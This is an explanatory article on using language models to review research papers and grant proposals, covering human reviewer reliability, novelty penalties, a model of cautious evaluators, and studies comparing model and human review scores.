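# Language models as reviewers of research papers and grant proposals

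## How papers and proposals are reviewed, and what language models are asked to do

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. The reviewers are experts in the same or a nearby field. Journals seldom pay them, and they usually have only a written document to judge. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write documents, can write a review of the same document in minutes. Journals, conferences, funders and individual reviewers have begun to try these programs.

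A model reviewer is a language model that scores, ranks or comments on a paper or proposal, either alone or for a human. The central question is what kind of research model reviewers favour. They may favour legible work, which states measures, baselines and milestones so that an outsider can check its merits from the text, and incremental work, which extends an established line of research by a step whose success is easy to foresee. They may rate poorly both speculative work, whose success or importance is very uncertain when it is judged, and long-horizon work, whose main benefits lie many years beyond the decision. Human reviewers could have the same leaning, so any comparison has to start with how humans have reviewed such work.

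### From submission to decision

A journal editor first decides whether to send a submitted paper out for review. Two or three reviewers then read it, comment on its methods, originality and importance, and recommend that the editor accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. Large computer science conferences follow a similar process on a fixed timetable. Reviewers give numerical scores, authors reply in writing, and a senior organiser makes the decision.

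Grant review has more stages than paper review. Much of the research on it concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They also judge whether the applicants have sufficient expertise and resources, and they weigh all three in an overall impact score, where 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor. NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) words the two scored questions as "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?"

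About three assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores before a panel meets. Some applications drop out without discussion. This first sorting, called triage, decides which applications go on to full expert review, and it is an obvious step to automate. For the remaining applications, NIH's *Cheat Sheet Reviewer Guide* (2026) prescribes an open discussion whose goal is "clarity, not consensus". The assigned reviewers then state their final scores, which set a range. The other panel members also score, and must give a reason if they score outside that range. NIH uses the averaged scores to set its funding line.

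Reviewing a paper differs from reviewing a proposal because a paper describes finished research, so a reviewer can compare the claims with the data, look for a missing control or ask for another analysis. Reviewers do this imperfectly. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, describes an experiment in which reviewers found, on average, two of eight planted weaknesses.

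A proposal describes results that do not exist yet, so funders must decide without knowing whether the experiment will work. Reviewers can check the plan, the preliminary data and the applicants' record, and a project that continues an established line of research will usually have more of these to show. Mistaken rejections are also harder to notice than in journal review, because an abandoned project never produces results. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, whereas *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that 33% to 48% of natural scientists give up a line of inquiry after a funder first turns it down.

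### Four jobs for a language model

People give language models four jobs in this process, which differ in how much the model's judgment can affect the decision.

The lightest task is polishing, in which a human reads the submission, forms an opinion and writes it down, and the model improves the prose. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that many reviewers already use models to draft or polish reviews, particularly at computer science conferences. A polished review still expresses the reviewer's opinion, as long as the reviewer checks that the rewording has not made it stronger or weaker. This is less certain with drafting, since a reviewer who starts from a model's draft may keep its opinions along with its sentences.

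A model can also give feedback on a human-written review, for instance by pointing out a vague criticism. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, tried this with randomly selected reviews and let the reviewers decide what to change.

The model has far more influence when it writes a separate review. It reads the submission and writes its own list of strengths and weaknesses, which an editor, a panel or the author can read alongside the human reviews. In an early large test, published in 2024, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced.

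Finally, a model can score or reject submissions alone. An editor might return a manuscript unread because a model predicts it has very little chance of a good review, and a funder might do the same with applications. If no human looks at the rejected submissions, any bias in the model's scores directly affects which ones are rejected, and nobody is in a position to notice it.

### Comparing two rankings

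Tests of model reviewers often report a rank correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two raters put the same items in the same order. Suppose two raters each rank five proposals from best (1) to worst (5):

| Proposal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
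| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n items without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

which for five proposals gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two identical orders give 1, two exactly opposite orders give −1, and orders with no relation to each other give values around 0.

ρ depends only on the order of the ranked items. If the ranks came from scores and Rater 2 added two points to each of their scores, their order would not change, and ρ would still be 0.8. A model can therefore show strong score inflation (a tendency to give higher scores than the comparison group gives to the same work) and still have an excellent rank correlation with human experts.

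### How far human experts agree

Studies of human reviewers more often report reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores carry no information about which application is better, to 1, where they depend only on the application.

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison imitated NIH review with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, explains that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number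 of weaknesses.

The result is limited because NIH had funded every one of those applications, some at once and some after revision, so the weak ones were missing. When all the applications are of similar quality, there is little real difference for the scores to reflect, and reliability falls towards zero however good the reviewers are. The finding therefore applies to the choice between good and very good applications, and does not show that reviewers cannot recognise a bad one.

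*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between different panels.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) had far more reviews per application. In the study, 412 scientists judged 48 proposals, with about 26 scientists reviewing each one. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. These proposals, too, were all eventually funded, half of them only after revision, so the figures probably understate agreement across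 a full pool of applications.

Among the review criteria, reviewers agreed least on significance, which would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, and most on the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers agree on the investigator because they can count an applicant's grants and publications, though a count can be reliable without being a valid measure of the project. If they are right, human reviewers agree most where the evidence is easiest to read, even when no language model is involved.

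Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?*, the largest recent source on complete pools of applications. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging reviews raises reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The funders typically obtained three to five reviews per application, which gave the average score a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Scores from the whole range of NIH applications give a similar figure for three reviewers. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

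In the Norwegian data, reviewers' stable habits of harshness or leniency explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from the particular application and from how each reviewer read it. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed somewhat more than other reviewers did, by about 15% of the average disagreement.

Reviewers also agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a funder that wants a language model to remove the weakest applications, but not for one that wants it to choose the best.

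Reviewers of grant proposals do sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* documents high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who judged applications to a European Union fellowship and training programme. Agreement is generally no higher for papers than for proposals. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average agreement of 0.17 among journal reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

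### A grant competition with a test for novelty inside it

Reviewers who disagree about individual proposals may still share a leaning. Boudreau and colleagues looked for one in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The first stage drew 150 proposals, each a few pages long, with ideas on an endocrine disease. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

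To measure novelty, a trained librarian tagged every proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings, a fixed vocabulary for indexing medical research. The average proposal received about 12 terms, which make 66 possible pairs. A proposal's novelty is the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 22 million publications. If 13 of the 66 pairs were new, novelty would be about 0.2. The measure captures new combinations of known subjects, so it misses ideas too new for the vocabulary to have a term for them, as the authors acknowledge, and presumably also bold approaches to familiar combinations.

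In the 2012 working paper, one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points. When the researchers subtracted 0.24 points from each proposal's score in turn, the proposal fell an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or about 4.5 percentile points. This is a novelty penalty, meaning that more novel work scores lower than less novel work of otherwise equal quality. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this penalty.

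The published version, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), does not contain the 4.5-point figure. It instead expresses novelty as a percentile and concentrates on 689 pairs for which the researchers knew the applicant's publication record. Other things equal, going from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a loss of 2.67 points out of 10. In 2012 the researchers had described the relation as close to a straight line, but in 2016 they traced the penalty largely to the most novel fifth of proposals and found that scores rose with novelty at the low end. So these evaluators liked moderate novelty but marked down very novel proposals.

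Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, but novelty itself cannot be, so the estimate depends on statistical controls for topic, applicant and format. In the raw data, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. The penalty remained when Boudreau and colleagues added many further controls, but they concede that very novel projects may actually have lower expected results. They also point out that evaluators did not disagree more about novel proposals, although more disagreement would be expected if some had seen a possible breakthrough and others a likely failure. The evidence comes from one disease and one university, and the proposals were short sketches of ideas.

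Christoph Riedl and his three co-authors favor the explanation that experts misread unfamiliar ideas because they judge them with mental models built for familiar ones. Riedl told Times Higher Education, in *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’* (2016), that funders could measure novelty separately and take it into account when they decide. More expertise would not obviously help, because evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a difference of roughly a point between the closest and most distant evaluators. The novelty penalty did not depend on how close they were.

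### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

Researchers usually test a model reviewer by measuring how closely its scores follow those of human experts. Noise in the experts' scores is enough to make the result hard to interpret. Even a judge who knew the exact average score that an unlimited number of reviewers would give each application could not be expected to have a correlation with a real panel above the square root of the panel's reliability. That limit is about 0.45 for a reliability of 0.2 and about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5. It holds for ordinary correlation and roughly for rank correlation. A model with a correlation of 0.4 might therefore be mediocre or nearly as good as the test allows, depending on the panel's reliability.

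Shared bias is the worse problem because adding reviewers does not remove it. If all reviewers mark down very novel work, its average score will also be too low, and Boudreau and colleagues stress that neither averaging nor blinding can correct this. Suppose that proposal E in the table above is the speculative one and would turn out best, followed by A, B, C and D. Rater 1's ranking then has a ρ of 0 with the true order and Rater 2's has −0.2, although the two raters' rankings have a ρ of 0.8 with each other. A model that ranked all five proposals correctly would look useless when compared with either rater, whereas one that reproduced Rater 1's ranking, including its mistake about E, would score 0.8 against Rater 2 and look like a good substitute for an expert.

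Telling those two models apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as how often later researchers cite the work, or its disruption index, which measures whether they cite it instead of its predecessors or along with them. Human review scores have predicted such outcomes inconsistently. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that an analysis of some 130,000 NIH grants linked better scores to more citations and patents, but that a reanalysis found the scores predicted results only within the top 2%. They had almost no predictive value between 2% and 20%, where NIH and other funders usually set the cutoff.

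## Why a model reviewer might undervalue speculative and long-term work

The theoretical case starts from an argument about measurement that economists made long before language models existed. Several of its premises also apply to human reviewers, so each has to be examined separately.

### Rewarding what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer pays for performance but can measure only part of the job. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to spend more time on the basic skills that tests measure.

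In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and an hour on either takes the same effort. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task and nothing for the other, the worker moves every hour to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, provided the worker will do some work without one. Employers can also split the job, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another person the remaining tasks.

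In research funding, the funder is the employer, the applicant is the worker, and the bonus is a grant that depends on a review score. The argument applies only if part of a project's value is easy to measure, such as a benchmark result, and part is diffuse, such as the later work that a new method makes possible. Applicants must also have too little time to do both well, and scores must respond more to the measurable part. Applicants will then shift towards measurable work, even if every score is the best estimate the evidence allows.

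This shift can do harm, but it doesn't always. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which total value is the sum of two features that compete for the same resources, and pursuing only one of them leads to values of 4.25 and 0. If both features start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. A funder that currently selects poorly might therefore gain from a measurable target, while one that already selects well has more to lose.

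Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. This suits goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone, better than goals they can't, such as helping someone find out what is true. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, on top of institutional pressures that already favor what is easy to measure. A model reviewer could most easily be trained to agree with past review scores, which exist in large numbers, whereas the value of a long-term project may take decades to appear.

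One objection is that people usually notice and correct a new method that pursues the wrong goal, and Christiano accepts that this will work for a while. Such correction is harder in grant review, where mistaken rejections seldom come to light. But his essay describes a possible path for society as a whole and has no data on reviewers, so it gives a reason to look for a bias but is not evidence of one.

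### Two projects and a cautious evaluator

An evaluator can prefer measurable work even if nobody has trained or paid it to do so. Suppose project A has a measurable value of 6 and a diffuse value of 2, while project B has 3 and 8. Their true totals are 8 and 11. The evaluator sees measurable value exactly but has only partial information about diffuse value, which it estimates as

3 + r × (true diffuse value − 3).

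Here 3 is the average diffuse value of all projects, and r is the reliability of the evaluator's information. At r = 0 the estimate for every project is the average, and at r = 1 it is exact. With r = 0.25, the evaluator estimates A's diffuse value at 2.75 and B's at 4.25, so A scores higher overall, 8.75 to 7.25.

| Reliability r | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 7.25 |
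| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |

In general A scores 9 − r and B scores 6 + 5r, so B wins only if r exceeds 0.5.

This kind of discounting is sensible. The charity evaluator GiveWell defends it in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), noting that 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars are better evidence of a good restaurant than three reviews averaging 5. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate is an average of the prior expectation and the new evidence, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. That gives r = V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true diffuse values across projects and E is the variance of the error in the evaluator's reading. An r of 0.25 means E is three times V. The formula in the example then describes the evaluator's average estimate, since any single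 reading of B could be too high or too low.

The evaluator therefore ranks A first even though it doesn't favor measurable value for its own sake. This is the best ranking it can make with the information it has. Projects whose diffuse value looks like 8 to this evaluator have a true average of 4.25, and B happens to be one of the better ones. If a funder told the evaluator to weight diffuse value more than twice as heavily as measurable value, B would overtake A, but the same instruction would also promote projects whose diffuse value only looked high. Better information about B would help without promoting those projects.

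The evaluator can still choose the wrong average. As GiveWell concedes, it is often unclear which group to average over. If speculative projects have an average diffuse value of 6 and the evaluator compares B with them, its estimate of B's diffuse value rises to 6.5 and B's total rises to 9.5, which is higher than A's. Using the average of ordinary projects to judge an unusual one would be a bias in the strict sense.

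### Repeating the review

A model can review the same proposal many times at little cost, and averaging its scores reduces random variation. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), several models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a model's scores for the same paper was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging ten independent runs would cut Gemini's standard deviation to about 0.39.

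Averaging runs does not remove an error that they all share, and the same is true of averaging scores from a human panel. If each run has the same weak information about diffuse value, the average of a thousand runs is still 8.75 for A and 7.25 for B. For example, in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), averaging three GPT-5 mini reviews left the measured effects of rhetorical rewriting almost unchanged.

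Using several models as reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because their errors tend to overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two chatbot answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation c, the judges are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. For ten judges built from five small open models, the correlation was 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more errors in common. Neither result concerns the long-term value of research,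 where models' errors might be more or less correlated.

Consistency among model reviewers is weak evidence of their accuracy. In *APRES* (2026), committees of models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with each other less often than two human committees at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021. *APRES* treats the lower disagreement as a sign that the models judge quality more reliably, but the committees would also agree if they shared the same error.

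### Reasons specific to language models

The argument so far applies to any evaluator with weak information, human or model. A model reviewer would be worse than a human one only if it had less information about diffuse value, used a worse average, or had learned a preference that human reviewers lack.

Training is one possible source of a preference for safer work. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, warn that systems trained mainly on prominent journals and existing citations may reproduce and even amplify the conservatism of those sources. There is evidence of such conservatism in human grant decisions. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 renewal cycles of NIH's R01 research grants between 1980 and 2015. They found that NIH renewed riskier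 grants at markedly lower rates on all four of their measures of risk, which included disruptiveness and departure from the researcher's earlier work.

A model that copied these decisions perfectly would be exactly as conservative as the humans. A model that learned to predict the typical opinion of a proposal could be more conservative, because it would miss the one reviewer on a human panel who is sometimes enthusiastic about an odd idea. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In their choice experiment, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed more, and those with the most expertise on a proposal had a stronger preference for disagreement. A model that gives only the expected score leaves out this disagreement. It is uncertain how much information is lost, since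 Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement about novel proposals in their grant competition.

A model may also know less about a project than a specialist who reads the same document. The specialist may remember a failed attempt that nobody published, or know that a technique works only in a few laboratories. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how authors and reviewers adapt to each other, cites a test in which an auditor looked for methodological problems in the output of automated research systems. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the workflow files. The test concerned flaws rather than promise, but it shows how much an evaluator can miss with only the text. A model with search tools can find what others have published, but not what specialists only tell each other.

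Rubrics, the lists of criteria that guide a model's scoring, could add a tilt of their own. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, describe the trade-off exactly. They take the average score that all eligible reviewers would give without a checklist as the target. The expected squared error of a committee that uses one is then

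error = variance of the committee's average + (shift in the average score)².

A checklist makes reviewers' scores vary less because they look at the same issues, but it can also shift the average score because they may neglect whatever is not on the list. In simulated reviews by language models, a checklist learned from past reviews cut the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS 2021 papers and by 21% on ICLR 2022 papers.

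These gains are large, but they shrink as the committee grows. Suppose a checklist halves the variance of one reviewer's score from 1 to 0.5 but also shifts all the scores in the same direction. With three reviewers, the checklist reduces the error of the average score as long as the shift is below about 0.41 points. With 30 reviewers, the limit is about 0.13, because averaging has already removed most of the variance. The shift is therefore the main concern when averaging many cheap model reviews.

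The checklist of Liu, Guo and colleagues also includes only points that a reviewer can check against the paper and its supplementary material. This makes sense for catching mistakes, but it leaves out whether the question is important. A reviewer who uses it can mark down a speculative project for being incomplete but can't give it credit for its importance.

The way models apply rubrics may be a further problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models gave lower levels than human raters and made many of the same errors as another kind of automated judge. Possible causes include overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid the top levels, though the data could not separate them. Such a tendency would hurt B more than A, since the case for B depends on one outstanding quality.

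### Reasons to expect the opposite

Models are trained on text from far more fields than any human reviewer has read. A model may therefore recognize a method from another field and what it has achieved there, even when an expert in the project's own field sees no value in it. In the example, this would raise r for the projects that combine distant subjects.

A model also has no career interests. Human reviewers may have built their reputations on a theory that a proposal threatens, or may compete with the applicant for money. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega count the models' lack of career interests as an advantage, but stress that it does not make them neutral. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, writing in Times Higher Education, considers it a drawback because a model has no stake in whether a finding is true and cannot be embarrassed to be wrong. Both views could be right, since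 a reviewer without career interests may also have little reason to work hard at understanding a difficult idea.

Funders can also change a model's criteria by rewriting its instructions. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) shows how much this could matter, using a formal model in which scientists value an experiment by how much it changes beliefs. Suppose 70% of a field is sure that there is no life on Mars, 30% is equally sure that there is, and an experiment could settle the matter. The result is worth 1 to each person it proves wrong and 0 to everyone else. If reviewers score the proposal by what they expect to learn themselves, they all give it 0, because they all expect to be right. If they score it by what they expect their colleagues to learn, the 70% give it 0.3 and the 30% give it 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

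The same proposal is thus worthless or fairly valuable depending on the question the reviewer answers. A funder can instruct a model to consider what the whole field would learn. It can also request separate scores for soundness, originality and long-term potential, as Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega suggest, and flag a project as high-risk and high-reward if it scores low on soundness but high on the other two. Funders can give human reviewers the same instructions, so models have an advantage only if they follow them more reliably. Instructions also can't give a model information it lacks.

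Gross and Bergstrom also give a reason to consider papers and proposals separately. Reviewers credit a surprising result when they read the paper, but they may not foresee it when they read the proposal. So a model that treats novel papers fairly might still undervalue novel proposals.

### Four claims to test separately

The hypothesis that model reviewers undervalue speculative and long-term work combines four claims: they reward clear presentation, reward quantification, penalize novelty and penalize distant benefits. Any of these could be true without the others.

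A comparison with humans has to measure how much a feature changes each side's scores. Let M₁ and M₀ be the model's scores with and without the feature, and H₁ and H₀ the human scores. The quantity of interest is

D = (M₁ − M₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

If a clearer text raises the model's score from 7.0 to 7.6 and the human score from 5.5 to 5.8, D is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The model's generally higher scores don't affect D because it compares only the changes. If the model and the human reviewers use different ranges of the scale, each change should first be divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding set of scores.

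D shows whether models and humans differ, but not which is right. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compares four models with human reviewers on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. It uses "bias" to mean any directional difference between models and humans, so a model that exactly copies a human prejudice would count as unbiased.

Clear presentation is the easiest feature to test, because an experimenter can rewrite a proposal while keeping the research the same. Models and human experts should score both versions, with each expert seeing only one. To support the claim that models are worse, the clearer version must raise their scores more than it raises the experts' scores. An equal gain would mean that humans reward presentation just as much. Some gain is reasonable, since a clear text gives the reader better information.

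To test whether models reward quantification, an experimenter has to add numbers without making the text clearer or the project better. Wrong or irrelevant numbers make the best test, because a good reviewer should give no credit for them. If adding them raises the model's scores more than the scores of experts who had time to check, the model has the stronger concreteness bias, a tendency to credit numbers, citations and technical detail whether or not they are correct. A preference for A over B would not show this bias, since the cautious evaluator also prefers A but gives no extra credit for numbers.

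Novelty is harder to isolate, because making an idea more novel changes the research itself. Researchers therefore need to compare model and human scores for the same large set of real papers or proposals, using a measure of novelty that comes from neither the model nor the human reviewers. Because human reviewers already mark down very novel proposals, the test is whether the model's scores fall more steeply than theirs as novelty rises. If they do, only evidence from outside the reviews can show whether the steeper fall is a mistake.

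To test whether a model undervalues distant benefits, an experimenter can write two versions of a proposal that promise the same benefit with the same probability of success, one in five years and the other in thirty. The probability must be the same because distant benefits are usually less certain, and a reviewer who gives them lower scores for that reason is not penalizing the delay. The test shows that the model undervalues distant benefits only if its scores fall more with the delay than those of experts who read the same versions and had the same instructions about how much the funder values late results.

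## Model and human reviews of the same papers

Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and compared its comments with human reviews of the same papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's comments overlapped with human feedback by about 31% for the journals and 39% for the conference, close to the overlap between human reviewers. This overlap does not show whether a model's scores are fair or its criticisms correct, but later studies with newer models have looked at both.

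### How high models score

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, review 991 submissions to ICLR 2023 and 450 to NeurIPS 2022. To prevent inflated scores, they told the model to be critical and gave it, for every possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. They instructed it to give each score only to papers at least as good as the reference for that score. Its scores still averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from the human reviewers.

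The model scored higher than human reviewers mainly on weak papers. When human reviewers gave an ICLR paper an average of 3.5, the model's score was 2.48 points higher on average, and when they gave an average of 7.5, it was 0.34 points lower. A second human panel would show some of the same pattern, because a paper with a very low average has usually had some bad luck with its reviewers, but luck can't explain why the model's overall average was higher.

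Zhu and colleagues also calculated that 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in their sample would have passed on the model's scores. This figure overstates the problem because they set the passing mark at 5, and the model's ICLR scores were all 3, 5, 6 or 8, so a paper could fail only by receiving a 3. Any conference that relied on such scores would choose a higher mark.

The model's scores depended heavily on the prompt. It gave an 8 to half of the ICLR submissions when the prompt included the reference papers, and to about two-thirds when it did not. A third prompt told the model to review as the harshest member of a top committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. With this prompt, it gave an 8 to only 7%, and the average score fell to about 5.8, from about 6.8 with the reference papers. That is close to the human average for the whole sample, but 73% of the papers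 now had a score of 6, so the scores gave much less information about which papers were better.

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, generated 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. They used five models and mainly two prompts, a longer and a shorter one. The score distributions they report imply that human reviewers averaged about 5.4. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 and OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real conference reviews, both averaged about 5.5, while Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 averaged between 6.5 and 6.8. With the shorter prompt, GPT-5's average rose to about 6.1, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 93% of the papers an 8.

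The same version of GPT-5 scored papers much more generously in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, averaging 6.8 on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 against a human average of 4.3. The prompts included the conference's guidelines and had the model fill in the review form one field at a time, with its earlier answers in view. But the human reviewers had changed too, since 4.3 is well below the human averages in the older samples. If a model has learned what score a decent paper usually gets, its scores will look inflated at a conference where reviewers have become stricter. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps for 60 papers from the same conference.

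| Study | Papers | Model | Human average | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 (2022–2023) | GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues, longer prompt | 1,000 (2021–2025) | GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues, longer prompt | 1,000 (2021–2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | 50 (2026) | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | 50 (2026) | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL | 4.3 | 7.9 each |
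| Baumann and colleagues | 60 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 (2026) | Claude | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Score inflation is therefore common, but its size depends on the model, the prompt and the human reviewers used for comparison. An editor who subtracted the same number from every model score would often correct too much or too little.

When a model gives a decision instead of a score, inflation means accepting too many papers. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, an open dataset of papers with their reviews. The benchmark was the human acceptance rate of about 67%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98% of the manuscripts, while o3 and GPT-5 came close to the human rate.

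A model can accept a realistic share of papers and still judge them poorly. Two reviewers who each accepted 67% of papers at random would agree on about 56% of them (0.67² + 0.33²). Verma and Landrum report that all six models, including o3 and GPT-5, did very poorly at picking the papers that the human reviewers had accepted.

### Whether models put papers in the same order

Inflated scores would matter little if models ranked papers well. In the test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human score. Scores from Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL were almost unrelated to the human scores, with correlations of −0.02 and 0.09. Both models gave nearly every paper about an 8, whether or not the conference later accepted it.

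As with grant panels, noise in the human scores limits how well a model can correlate with them. Żurawicki and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement within human panels of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. If 0.34 is roughly the reliability of one ICLR review, the average of four reviews has a reliability of about 0.67, and even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is no more than about 0.82. GPT-5 came fairly close to that limit, but the sample was only 50 papers, so its true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.75.

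Żurawicki and colleagues also added each model to the human panels as an extra reviewer and measured agreement again. Adding GPT-5 raised agreement slightly, to 0.36 at ICLR and 0.26 at NeurIPS, so it agreed with the human reviewers about as well as another human would have. Adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered agreement to 0.14 and 0.12. GPT-5 was the only model whose scores agreed meaningfully between the two prompts. The other models' scores depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the paper.

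GPT-5's result may be somewhat inflated. At ICLR, the gain in agreement fell from 0.023 for papers from 2021 to 0.004 for papers from 2025. The conference publishes its reviews, so some of the older ones may have been in GPT-5's training data. Zhu and colleagues tried to guard against this by asking GPT-5-mini whether it had seen each paper before, but models can't answer that reliably.

Baumann and colleagues report much weaker agreement. In their sample, model scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores but 0.49 with each other. They also studied real reviews from ICLR 2026, which they separated into human and AI reviews using a detector that had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Among 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher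 average AI score 71% of the time. Part of this gap is built in, because the organisers based their decisions on the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

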